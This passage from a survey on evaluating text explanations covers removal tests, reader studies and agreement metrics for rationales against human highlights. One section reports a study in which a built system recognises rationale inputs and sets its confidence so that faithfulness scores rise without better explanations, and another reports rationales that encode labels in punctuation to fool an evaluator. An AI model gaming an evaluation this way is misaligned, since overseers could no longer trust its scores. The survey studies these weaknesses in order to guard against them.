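$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{m(x) - m(r)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}$$

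For "worst" in the table, these give 0.89 and 0.56. If the classifier leaned towards "negative" and gave an empty text 0.85, the raw sufficiency of "worst" would still be 0.95, but the normalised score would be 0.50.

Normalising removed the weaker classifiers' general advantage on sufficiency. The nearly empty rationales for harmless WikiAttack comments had looked highly sufficient because RoBERTa classifies an empty text as harmless, but after normalising they were barely better than no rationale. In FEVER, removing the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalising largely removed this difference. Similar differences between labels remained in the film reviews and MultiRC, so a bias towards one label doesn't explain all of them.

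Even normalised scores kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, and Carton and colleagues warn that such changes could decide a close comparison. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that classifiers with the same architecture and similar accuracy can get very different scores on tests that mask one word after another. It includes a film review that a classifier never called negative, however many words the researchers masked. If a test counts how many words must be masked to change the prediction, every rationale for that review gets the worst possible score.

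Probabilities also don't show whether the classifier gets the answer right. Carton and colleagues therefore measured RoBERTa's accuracy on the human rationales alone, first after ordinary training and then after training on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than RoBERTa with the full text. On MultiRC, the ordinary classifier was more accurate when given only the rationale, even though sufficiency was 0.85. On e-SNLI, where sufficiency was 0.77, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell significantly, but training on rationales improved it.

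Some of this accuracy may come from the annotators' knowledge of the label. An annotator who marks only the praise in a mixed review removes the criticism that made the review hard to classify. In e-SNLI, the highlighting rules reveal the label more directly, since only neutral pairs have no highlighted words in the premise. Carton and colleagues kept the marker that separates the two sentences, so a classifier trained on the highlights could learn that an empty premise means "neutral" without using the meaning of any word.

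A long rationale can pass both tests and still contain many irrelevant words. To check for padding, Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the human rationales and recorded how quickly the scores fell. In the film reviews, WikiAttack and SST, sufficiency fell slowly, so the classifier didn't need every word. Comprehensiveness fell fairly quickly, which suggests that the deleted words were useful but redundant evidence rather than padding. In e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, as expected when words are useful only in combination. Leaving words out of a rationale probably affects a classifier's predictions less for a film review than for a pair of sentences.

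### A perfect match can fail

Carton and colleagues see a contradiction in these results. Researchers treat human rationales as the gold standard, but a model that reproduced them exactly could still get poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. One FEVER claim gives the release year of the album *No Way Out*. The annotator marked evidence for the date but left out the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency was 0.005. A model that highlighted the same words would get a token F1 of 1, even though the classifier loses nearly all its confidence when given only those words.

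A low score can result from an annotator's omission or from a problem with the classifier. In a WikiAttack comment with two insults, the rationale was fully sufficient but had a comprehensiveness of 0.001 because the annotator had missed the second insult. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. The annotator highlighted only those two words, which are clearly the reason for the contradiction. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, so RoBERTa's prediction depended on them, but sufficiency was 0.002. Carton and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had not learned that the two words conflict.

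These results conflict only if overlap and the removal tests are supposed to measure the same quality. DeYoung and colleagues intended the removal tests to measure faithfulness, and a good human rationale can fail them because the classifier works differently from a person.

### Texts unlike the training data

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on how a classifier handles texts that nobody would write. For example, a classifier trained on full reviews may be given only the word "worst", or a review with that word removed. Its confidence might fall because evidence is missing or because the text is strange.

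In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this objection incomplete. For a particular trained classifier, removing the words did cause the change in confidence, regardless of how another classifier would have responded. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and these tests partly reflect something else.

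Their example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure how much a word matters, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask symbol and compares the two predictions. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so the prediction for it depends on arbitrary influences such as BERT's random starting weights. The test could therefore assign "awful" different importance in two classifiers that had learned the same thing about it.

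Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing the same random words, including deleting them, masking them and replacing their internal representations with zeros. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeros than with masks. The same words were missing in both cases, so the difference must come from the method of removal.

Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every training text that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered the classifier's accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised its accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points.

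It also changed which explanation methods looked good. The table gives the average loss of confidence, in percentage points, when a classifier for sentence pairs receives only the words a method selects. Lower is better. Anchors searches for words that almost always keep the prediction the same, and random search tries many random selections and keeps the best.

| Method | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
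|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |

Anchors beats LIME by eight points with the ordinary classifier and loses by four with the other classifier. The negative value means the ordinary classifier was more confident about a few selected words than about the full sentences. Hase and colleagues explain that strange inputs make it easier to find selections that push confidence to an extreme. The strangeness of the inputs may not explain the whole change, though, because the two columns describe different classifiers, which may rely on different words.

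Counterfactual training doesn't help explain an existing classifier, because retraining produces a new one. It must be planned from the start. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses this approach, training the classifier on masked texts and adding a statistical check that the masked inputs used in the test still resemble the classifier's training data.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the scores can rise sharply without better explanations. They trained a second model to recognise whether an input was a full text, a rationale or a text with its rationale removed. Full texts went to the ordinary classifier, so its predictions and explanations generally stayed the same. The system gave the predicted label full confidence when the input was a rationale and zero confidence when the rationale had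 been removed. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based rationales and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly chosen words. LIME scored 0.38 without this manipulation.

Few researchers would build such a system to explain a real classifier. But an ordinary classifier may also treat cut-up texts differently from full ones without anyone intending it, and the scores alone would not reveal this. Counterfactual training makes such differences less likely, but it doesn't stop a rationale from working as a code. Hsia and colleagues imagine a selector that highlights a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. A person shown only a comma would notice the problem immediately. EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, is meant to detect such codes, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ones that received the best possible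 scores.

### What readers can work out

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, showed people rationales without the rest of the text. They were testing FRESH, their system that selects part of each text and trains a classifier only on the selected parts. For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items, three crowd workers guessed the label from each rationale and rated its readability from 1 to 5. Some rationales were a continuous passage and others were scattered words. Rationales chosen by the model or at random were about as long as the average human one, roughly 30% of a film review and 20% of a MultiRC text.

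| Rationale | Film reviews, correct | Film reviews, readability | MultiRC, correct | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random scattered words | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |
| Lei and colleagues' system, passage | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| Lei and colleagues' system, scattered words | 84% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.2 |
| FRESH, passage | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
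| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

Form alone can make a rationale much more useful to a reader. Readers found passages easier to read than scattered words in every comparison. The effect on accuracy is clearest for the random rationales, since neither the passages nor the words were chosen for their content. On film reviews, replacing scattered words with a passage of similar length raised accuracy from 65% to 84%.

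The 92% for FRESH is less impressive than it looks, because a random passage of more than 200 words is usually enough to tell whether a reviewer liked the film. FRESH added only eight percentage points over such a passage, and with 100 reviews, chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

Readability isn't a reliable guide to usefulness either. On MultiRC, passages from Lei and colleagues' system were much more readable than its scattered words, and readers were more confident about the passages (2.9 against 2.5 on a four-point scale) but right less often. Human rationales did far better than any model's on this dataset, perhaps because MultiRC questions depend on several sentences that may not be adjacent.

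Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, varied the length of the rationale instead. They used their system, LimitedInk, which can extract a rationale of any chosen length, to produce rationales for 100 film reviews at five lengths, from 10% to 50% of the text. They compared each rationale with random words of the same total length. No participant saw the same review twice, so nobody could piece a review together from several rationales.

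With rationales 10% as long as the text, readers guessed the sentiment correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. This difference could be chance, but there is no sign that LimitedInk's selection helped. The selection did help at greater lengths. At 40%, readers' F1 was about 0.80 for both labels with LimitedInk and about 0.70 with random words, and rationales longer than that added little.

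Very short rationales can also mislead. Shen and colleagues give the example of "life-affirming", which looks like praise without the "not" before it. Their results come from one dataset and one system, and people might choose a more informative 10%, but the results are a reason to doubt the common practice of training models to give the shortest rationale that preserves the prediction.

### How readers interpret the colours

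Attribution methods usually present a rationale as colour, with darker shades for more important words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 crowd workers each looked at 150 short review sentences and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. The shades were random, so the importance displayed was unrelated to a word's length or meaning.

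Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings rose with word length too, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were also higher for strongly positive or negative words, which suggests that people mixed their own judgement of the text with the model's. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

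The word-length effect appeared again in a German fact-checking study and in a third study that used real Integrated Gradients scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with longer texts from Wikipedia. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with equal-width bars above the words, the length effect disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

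Human and model highlights can differ in the features that cause these distortions. If an attribution method marks a full stop or "the" and a person marks "excellent", readers may discount the model's choice even when it accurately reflects the classifier. A reader study that shows one rationale as shaded words and another as a plain phrase also partly compares display formats.

### Predicting a model's next answer

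A rationale might also help someone predict what the model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether six forms of explanation do this, using the language model GPT-5-mini in place of human readers. They asked three small language models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. They then gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to the first question and had it predict that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

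Three of the forms put the results of an attribution method into a fixed template that quoted the most important word, the most important sentence, or both. For the fourth, another language model rewrote the attribution results as one fluent sentence. The models themselves wrote the other two, which were a justification after the answer and step-by-step reasoning before it. The table gives averages over the three models, and the gain is the increase in predictions that exactly matched the model's real answer.

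| Explanation | Average words | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Most important word | 10 | −0.3 |
| Justification after the answer | 23 | 3.5 |
| Rewritten attribution | 31 | 2.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33 | 21.5 |
| Most important sentence | 37 | 13.8 |
| Sentence and word | 46 | 8.6 |

Length can't explain this ranking. The rewritten attributions and the step-by-step reasoning differ by about three words on average, but their gains differ by 19 points. Adding the most important word to the sentence made the explanation longer but less useful. This second comparison is less certain because, with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, on one of the three models, both forms gained 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning gained 17.9.

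The gap between the word and the sentence is harder to interpret because the sentence form contains far more text as well as using a different unit. Nine of the ten words in the shortest form belong to the template, so the predictor gets only one word of evidence. In one example, the model's answer is "Arthur Woolf" and the important word is "Arthur", which the predictor already had. Separating the effects of unit and length would require comparing scattered words with a sentence of equal length, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

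Another possible reason for the large gains is that the predictor never saw the passage, so an explanation could help just by quoting it. Hong and Roth write that the predictor sees the original input, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question is when that office was founded. This would also explain why rewriting did so badly, since a concise rewrite drops details that were irrelevant to the first question but might answer the second.

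Two other results fit this explanation. The predictor gained an average of 19.6 points from a different model's step-by-step reasoning, compared with 21.5 from the model's own, so about nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning. On Llama, random sentences from the passage gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. But two questions about one passage may concern the same sentence, so the most important sentence for the first could contain the answer to the second.

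Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate the other models, with or without those models' explanations as extra training material. The small model could read the passage when it answered new questions. Training on the quoted sentences no longer helped, changing its exact matches by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, which suggests that the reasoning is more than a substitute for the missing passage.

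## Procedures for a fairer comparison

Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating explanations, but the problems described so far suggest a sequence of precautions. A researcher can record how people made their highlights, convert both rationales to one unit, choose a metric that suits what each rationale was meant to mark, control for length, report how random rationales and those of other people would score, and put the human rationales through the same tests as the model's. Each step removes a source of error, but most still allow a poor rationale to score well.

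### Recording how people made their highlights

Readers need the exact request, any worked examples, the smallest piece of text annotators could select, and whether they could drag across several words. They also need to know whether annotators received the label or chose it, and how the researchers merged several people's marks. These details let readers work out the highest possible score.

Annotators don't always do what the instructions ask. Participants in Sullivan and colleagues' study marked about as much under the "ALL" wording as under the others, so a dataset can describe its highlights as exhaustive when they are not. Publishing the lengths of the highlights along with the instructions guards against this. In ERASER, the lengths show that the exhaustive highlights of film reviews are also coarser.

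Rules for merging annotators' highlights need the same care because small differences in wording can change which words are kept. Each hateful or offensive post in HateXplain has highlights from two or three people. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (Kim, Lee and Sohn, 2022) averages these marks and keeps a word if the average is over 0.5. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps a word if at least 50% of the annotators marked it. With three annotators, both rules require two votes. With two annotators, the first rule keeps only words that both marked, while the second keeps every word that either marked.

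Muscato and colleagues report an average IOU of 0.35 between annotators, apparently for HateXplain, although the paper prints the other dataset's name twice. If two people each mark 5.5 of a post's 23.4 tokens with that much overlap, both mark about 2.8 of the same tokens, and at least one of them marks about 8.1. Marking the whole post would then give a token F1 of 0.22 if the reference keeps only the tokens both people marked, and 0.51 if it keeps every token either person marked.

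### Converting both rationales to one unit

Marked words can be converted to marked sentences by counting a sentence as marked if it contains a marked word. In the review that praises the two leads, one rationale marks "joy" and "grinning", another marks "a joy to watch", and a third marks the whole second sentence. After conversion, all three mark the second sentence, so they agree perfectly. The reverse conversion does not work, because turning a marked sentence into 15 marked words would treat "the" as evidence, which the annotator never claimed.

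The drawback of comparing rationales by sentence is that a model gets the same credit for marking "the" in the second sentence as for marking "joy". If the whole text is one sentence, every rationale matches every other.

Counting any marked word also rewards scattered marks. A film review in ERASER has 774 tokens in about 37 sentences, and people highlighted about 67 tokens in nearly nine passages. If a program marked 67 tokens at random, it would touch about 84% of the sentences:

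$$1 - \left(\frac{36}{37}\right)^{67} \approx 0.84$$

The human passages would touch about nine sentences, or 24%, if each were in a different sentence. The random program would have a token F1 of about 0.09. After both rationales are converted to whole sentences, its F1 would be about 0.38, close to the 0.39 for marking every sentence. The two rationales were equally long before the conversion, but afterwards the program's covers more than three times as much of the review as the human one.

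A safer method is to rank the sentences by the attribution scores of their words and select as many as the person did. The researcher still has to choose between adding the scores, which favours long sentences, and averaging them, which favours short ones. The researcher also has to recalculate chance agreement for the new unit. When Kamp and colleagues compared attribution methods by phrase instead of by token, agreement rose, but chance agreement rose almost as much.

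Reporting scores by both sentence and word is more informative than reporting only one. If a model scores well by sentence but badly by word, it marks mostly the same sentences as the human annotators but different words within them. If it scores badly by both, it marks mostly different sentences.

### Choosing between precision and recall

The meaning of precision and recall depends on whether the human rationale, the model rationale or both were meant to include all the evidence. A model rationale counts as exhaustive here if the method is designed to select everything that supports the output, and as selective if the method has a limit, such as the three best sentences.

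| | Exhaustive model rationale | Selective model rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Exhaustive human rationale** | Precision and recall | Precision |
| **Selective human rationale** | Recall | Neither is reliable alone |

When only the human rationale is exhaustive, recall will be low because the model had to leave evidence out. Precision is still a fair measure of whether the words the model chose are evidence. When only the model's rationale is exhaustive, precision penalises the model for finding evidence that the annotator had no reason to mark, but recall still measures whether it found what the annotator did mark. When both rationales are selective, the model and the annotator may have picked different pieces of good evidence.

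If precision is the only measure, an explanation can score well by highlighting a single safe word. In the 20-word review, highlighting only "worst" gives a precision of 1 against all four annotators. Mathew and colleagues report that the three most common content words in HateXplain's highlights for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts. A fixed list of three words, without a classifier, could therefore find a fairly safe word in nearly half of the offensive posts.

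A rationale that marks every word always has a recall of 1, so recall alone can mislead. A table that reports either precision or recall should also report the other, along with the length of the rationale. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* reports both precision (0.937) and recall (0.579) for its model on HateXplain. Evidently, most of the words the model marks are ones people also mark, but it finds only about three-fifths of the words people mark.

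Using the table also requires knowing which rationales are exhaustive. One check is to show annotators the words that only the model marked and ask whether those words are also evidence. FEVER's organisers did something similar with newly retrieved sentences. But annotators who see only the model's suggestions may accept too many of them, so the check should include some words chosen at random.

### Matching length or avoiding a cut-off

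If the model selects as many tokens as the person marked in each text, precision, recall and F1 are equal, and the model gains no advantage by selecting only one safe word or by marking everything. Because the human highlight sets the length, this comparison tests only which words the model chooses.

Matching the length of machine rationales to the human average is a weaker fix. Mathew and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring tokens in each post because annotators highlighted about five on average. A five-token rationale can have a token F1 of at most 0.57 when the annotator marked only two tokens.

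AUPRC avoids the cut-off, but it needs a ranking, and a language model that quotes its reasons doesn't provide one. If the model quotes only "worst", the other 19 words are tied for last place. Against "worst movie I have seen", its AUPRC is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.40$$

because the first word recovers a fifth of the phrase at full precision, and the rest arrives only when every word has been included. The attribution method in the earlier AUPRC example scored 0.61 against the same phrase. The quotation loses points for having no second choice. To compare the two, a researcher could cut the attribution method's list to the length of the quotation, or ask the language model to rank its words.

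### Reporting chance and human agreement

People marked about 23% of the tokens in HateXplain, so marking tokens at random at the same rate would give a token F1 of roughly 0.23, and marking every token would give about 0.38. Mathew and colleagues trained a version of BERT to pay attention to the words people had highlighted. When they used its attention weights as a rationale, its token F1 was 0.411, which is barely better than marking every token, but the score alone doesn't show that.

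Agreement between annotators can affect the comparison just as much. An IOU of 0.35 between annotators corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52. On HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians annotated by two experts, the IOU was 0.67, or a token F1 of about 0.80. The model in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* scores 0.651 on HateXplain and 0.745 on HateBRXplain. It exceeds the agreement between crowd workers in English but falls short of the agreement between experts in Portuguese, even though its Portuguese score is higher.

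Even this comparison slightly favours the model, at least on HateXplain. The model is scored against a merged reference, in which some of each person's quirks have cancelled out, while the annotators are scored against one another. It is fairer to compare the model with each annotator separately and average the results. Comparing each annotator with the majority vote, as DeYoung and colleagues did, favours the annotators instead.

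Beating the human figure doesn't prove much when the annotators were careless. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had crowd workers mark factual errors in short promotional texts about hotels. These marks are not rationales, but the scoring problem is the same. For the shorter hotel descriptions, counting any overlap regardless of error type, the results were:

| Compared with the second set of annotators | Passages marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
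|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of annotators | 144 | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 298 | 0.210 | 0.464 | 0.289 |

GPT-4o slightly exceeded the human baseline here by marking about twice as many passages as people did, although Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no language model reached it. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly more than half contained no error. The low human agreement in this case partly reflects poor work, so it is an easy baseline to exceed.

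A model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on three tasks, including finding errors in computer-written weather reports and phone descriptions. The researchers judged about 45% of a sample of human annotations correct, and about 50% of a sample from the models. Only 24% of the characters in the models' correct annotations overlapped with human annotations, or 51% if the type of error didn't have to match. Human agreement shows how consistent annotators are, so their accuracy needs a separate check.

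### Testing human rationales in the same way

Any test of a model's rationales can include human ones as a baseline, as Jain and colleagues did when they showed readers both. To be fair, the baseline also needs to take the same form as the model's rationales. If the model's rationale is five scattered words, readers should see five scattered words from the human highlight, as well as the complete highlight.

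Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights for 40 posts on a scale from 1 to 5, but didn't include human highlights as a baseline. For one post, four of the five gave the highlights a 4 for plausibility and the other gave a 3. For another, the ratings ranged from 1 to 4. The second post relies on an implied insult, so people might have disagreed as much about highlights made by a person. Without ratings of human highlights, we can't tell whether the post or the model caused the disagreement.

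Running removal tests on the same rationales also guards against models that have learned to imitate human highlights. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* introduces supervised rational attention (SRA), which trains one of BERT's attention heads to match the words that people marked. Increasing the weight on this matching from 0 to 100 raised IOU-F1 from 0.019 to 0.572 but hardly changed classification accuracy.

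The attention had become far more human-like, but the classifier may have been making its decisions in much the same way. Removing SRA's highlights affected the prediction no more than removing those from an ordinary BERT model's attention (comprehensiveness was 0.417 for SRA at the researchers' chosen weight and 0.447 for BERT), although the two sets of highlights may have differed in length.

### References that keep disagreement

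A single reference hides the differences between annotators, and each way of merging hides them differently. For the four people who marked "worst", "worst movie", "worst movie I have seen" and the whole review, the possible references are:

| Rule | Reference | Token F1 of "worst" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone marked it | "worst" | 1 |
| More than half marked it | "worst movie" | 0.67 |
| At least half marked it | "worst movie I have seen" | 0.33 |
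| Anyone marked it (union) | the whole review | 0.10 |

A graded reference would give "worst" a value of 1, "movie" 0.75, "I", "have" and "seen" 0.5, and every other word 0.25. This keeps the disagreement between annotators but doesn't show whether a low value comes from a minority view or a different unit. "Cinema" gets 0.25 only because one annotator had to mark whole sentences.

Muscato and colleagues discuss a real post attacking people who support immigration. Three annotators marked six, eight and five words. One version of SRA, trained on majority highlights, marked exactly the six words that at least two annotators had chosen. Another version, trained on graded highlights, marked all nine words that any annotator had chosen. Measured against the majority highlight, the first version has a token F1 of 1 and the second 0.80. Measured against the union of the three highlights, the scores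 are reversed. Muscato and colleagues take the longer highlight as a sign that graded training captures more of the variety in human reasons. But the three additional words all came from the one annotator who had labelled the post offensive instead of hateful, so the union mixes reasons for two different labels.

In their main experiment, they trained two kinds of model, SRA and masked rationale prediction (MRP), on several types of merged highlights. MRP, developed by Kim and colleagues, first trains BERT to fill in hidden human marks and then trains it to classify posts. The table shows some of the results. "Random" means training on randomly sampled tokens.

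| Model and training highlights | HateXplain IOU-F1 | HateXplain token F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain IOU-F1 | HateBRXplain token F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
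| SRA, random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

On HateXplain, when MRP uses union instead of majority highlights, its IOU-F1 more than triples and its AUPRC falls by two-thirds. A difference between the metrics may partly explain this, since IOU-F1 and token F1 use a yes-or-no reference while AUPRC uses the graded one. But that difference applies to every row, and no other row shows a reversal this large.

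More likely, the two rows come from different scoring programs. The scores for MRP with majority highlights match, to the third decimal place, those published in 2022 by Kim and colleagues, who followed HateXplain's metrics, which compare individual spans. Muscato and colleagues instead define IOU over all the marked tokens in a text. A highlight with gaps can therefore fail under one program and pass under the other, as when "worst", "movie" and "seen" are compared with "worst movie I have seen".

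Other results also support this explanation. On HateBRXplain, where Kim and colleagues had published nothing to reuse, there is no reversal, and majority highlights beat union highlights on all three metrics. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues report a correlation of 0.01 between IOU-F1 and AUPRC across the ten models tested. Leaving out MRP with majority highlights and one other model whose scores match older published ones raises the correlation to about 0.39, close to the 0.35 for HateBRXplain. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the two omitted models clearly caused most of the apparent conflict between the metrics.

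The third result comes from a study that kept the scoring the same throughout. Tsukamoto and Li, in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification* (2026), trained BERT on HateXplain with different merged highlights and scored every version against the three original ones:

| Training highlights | Accuracy | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
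| Average | 0.697 | 0.132 | 0.448 | 0.664 |
| Everyone marked it | 0.685 | 0.139 | 0.531 | 0.820 |
| Majority | 0.684 | 0.141 | 0.562 | 0.859 |
| Anyone marked it | 0.676 | 0.141 | 0.579 | 0.873 |
| Sampled | 0.690 | 0.144 | 0.569 | 0.872 |

Majority and union highlights both had an IOU-F1 of 0.141 here, so switching between them produced nothing like the jump to 0.495. The training method differs from MRP, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

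A random ranking would score an AUPRC of about 0.23, so this version of MRP, at 0.239, apparently ranked words no better than chance. Such a ranking should not give a token F1 of 0.534 against a majority reference. It could against a union reference, because marking every token would score about 0.51 with two annotators and more with three. Muscato and colleagues define the yes-or-no reference only as the human rationale, so it is unclear whether the reference changes with the training highlights.

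Their definition of IOU-F1 has a further complication. The main text describes a threshold of 0.5, but the appendix gives the formula

$$\text{IOU-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot IOU}{1 + IOU}$$

which is algebraically identical to token F1. If they had used it, the two columns would agree for each text. IOU-F1 is lower in every row, so they probably used the threshold.

It is also surprising that SRA had its best IOU-F1 on HateXplain when it learned from random tokens. If the tokens came from the whole post, they would have contained no information about what people marked, and a token F1 of 0.635 would be very hard to explain. It seems more likely that Muscato and colleagues sampled from the words that annotators had marked. Random training also beat majority training by only 0.018 on IOU-F1, in a single run, and did worse on token F1 and AUPRC. On HateBRXplain it did far worse on all three metrics.

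Muscato and colleagues conclude that models trained on graded, union or random highlights generally score better. The evidence on agreement with people is mixed. SRA achieved its best token F1 and AUPRC on HateXplain with graded highlights, but its best token F1, AUPRC and IOU-F1 on HateBRXplain with majority highlights. Its IOU-F1 and token F1 with majority highlights match previously published figures on both datasets, so the lead of majority highlights on HateBRXplain may have the same weakness as the MRP comparison.

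*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales* makes such a mixed comparison when it reports that SRA's IOU-F1 is 2.4 times that of the best earlier model. It takes the earlier scores from previous papers, in which the attention of an ordinary BERT model has an IOU-F1 of 0.130 and a token F1 of 0.497. Its own BERT model, without training on highlights, scores only 0.019 and 0.122. The researchers read a different attention head, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap shows that old and new scores aren't interchangeable. On AUPRC, SRA's 0.753 is hardly better than MRP's 0.745 and slightly below ordinary BERT's 0.778.

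Tsukamoto and Li also tested a way to keep variation in training without a graded reference. In each pass through the data, their method randomly chooses for each post whether to use the words that everyone marked, those the majority marked or those anyone marked. It had the best IOU-F1 in the table, but only by 0.003. Its accuracy is within the margin of error of the majority version's, since a test set of 1,924 posts gives a standard error of about 0.01. They acknowledge that each result comes from a single run.

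Averaged highlights did much worse than majority highlights on all three agreement metrics in this study, whereas graded highlights helped SRA on HateXplain. The two teams trained their models differently, so whether graded highlights help may depend on how the model learns from them. For evaluation, the simplest way to account for disagreement between annotators is to keep each annotator's highlights separate, score the model against each set, and report the average and range of the scores.

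### Scoring whole spans

The strict threshold in IOU-F1 made some of these results hard to interpret. Research on language models that mark errors or propaganda in a text offers alternatives. Kasner and colleagues avoid Cohen's kappa because it requires a fixed list of items to judge, whereas annotators can mark any number of spans anywhere. Kappa can be computed over tokens, but then a five-word phrase counts as five separate decisions.

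One of their measures gives partial credit for overlap, counted in characters. Precision is the average share of each model span that overlaps with a human span, and recall is the average share of each human span that the model covered. If the model marks only "worst", the F1 is 0.63 when the human span is "worst movie" and 0.36 when it is "worst movie I have seen". IOU-F1 is 0 in both cases. If the model marks "worst movie" and "seen" within the longer human span, and the researcher adds the two overlaps together, the F1 is 0.79.

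Partial credit removes the sudden drop at 0.5, but as Kasner and colleagues acknowledge, the score still depends on the size of the spans. The score can also rise when a model splits a span into smaller ones. A model that marks "worst movie" and "my friends" has a precision of 0.5 against the five-word phrase. If it lists "worst" and "movie" as separate spans, precision rises to 0.67, although the marked words are the same. Researchers can prevent this by joining neighbouring spans before scoring.

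Another measure, gamma, finds the best pairing between two sets of spans and calculates how far the pairs differ in position and category. It corrects for chance and gives some credit for spans that are close but don't overlap. A perfect match scores 1. In the propaganda task, the expert annotators scored only 0.31 with one another before they discussed their differences, so the best language model's score of 0.16 is less poor than it first appears.

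Gamma is undefined if either side marks nothing, which matters for normal posts in HateXplain and harmless comments in WikiAttack. For these texts, Kasner and colleagues use $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of spans that the other side marked. A model that marks two phrases in a harmless comment scores 1/3. A model that never marks anything would score 1 on every such comment, so this measure is useful only alongside another. Kasner and colleagues also correlate the number of spans that each side marked across texts to catch annotators who mark too much or skip items, but a model that always marks twice as many spans as people would still have a perfect correlation.

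### The 20-word review under the full procedure

Four people read the review "This is the worst movie I have seen all year, and my friends left the cinema before it was over", and one of them had to mark whole sentences. That person's highlight can only be compared with the model's rationale by sentence. Because the review is a single sentence, any rationale would match the highlight, so it provides no evidence about the model and the comparison should exclude it.

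The other three highlights differ in unit. The review has two clauses of ten words each, and converting the highlights to clauses puts all three in the first clause. None of the three people marked "left the cinema before it was over", so their highlights are selective. A one-word model rationale is selective too, so precision and recall should be reported together. The table averages the scores over the three annotators and includes scores for chance, for marking everything, and for human agreement.

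| Rationale | Clause marked | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" | First | 1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| "I" | First | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| "friends" | Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole review | Both | 0.13 | 1 | 0.23 |
| One random word | Either | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One annotator against another | First | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

"Worst" agrees with the three annotators at least as well as they agree with one another. It also scores well above marking the whole review, which had scored higher than "worst" when the five-word phrase was the only reference. The word scores also distinguish "worst" from "I", which the clause comparison can't do.

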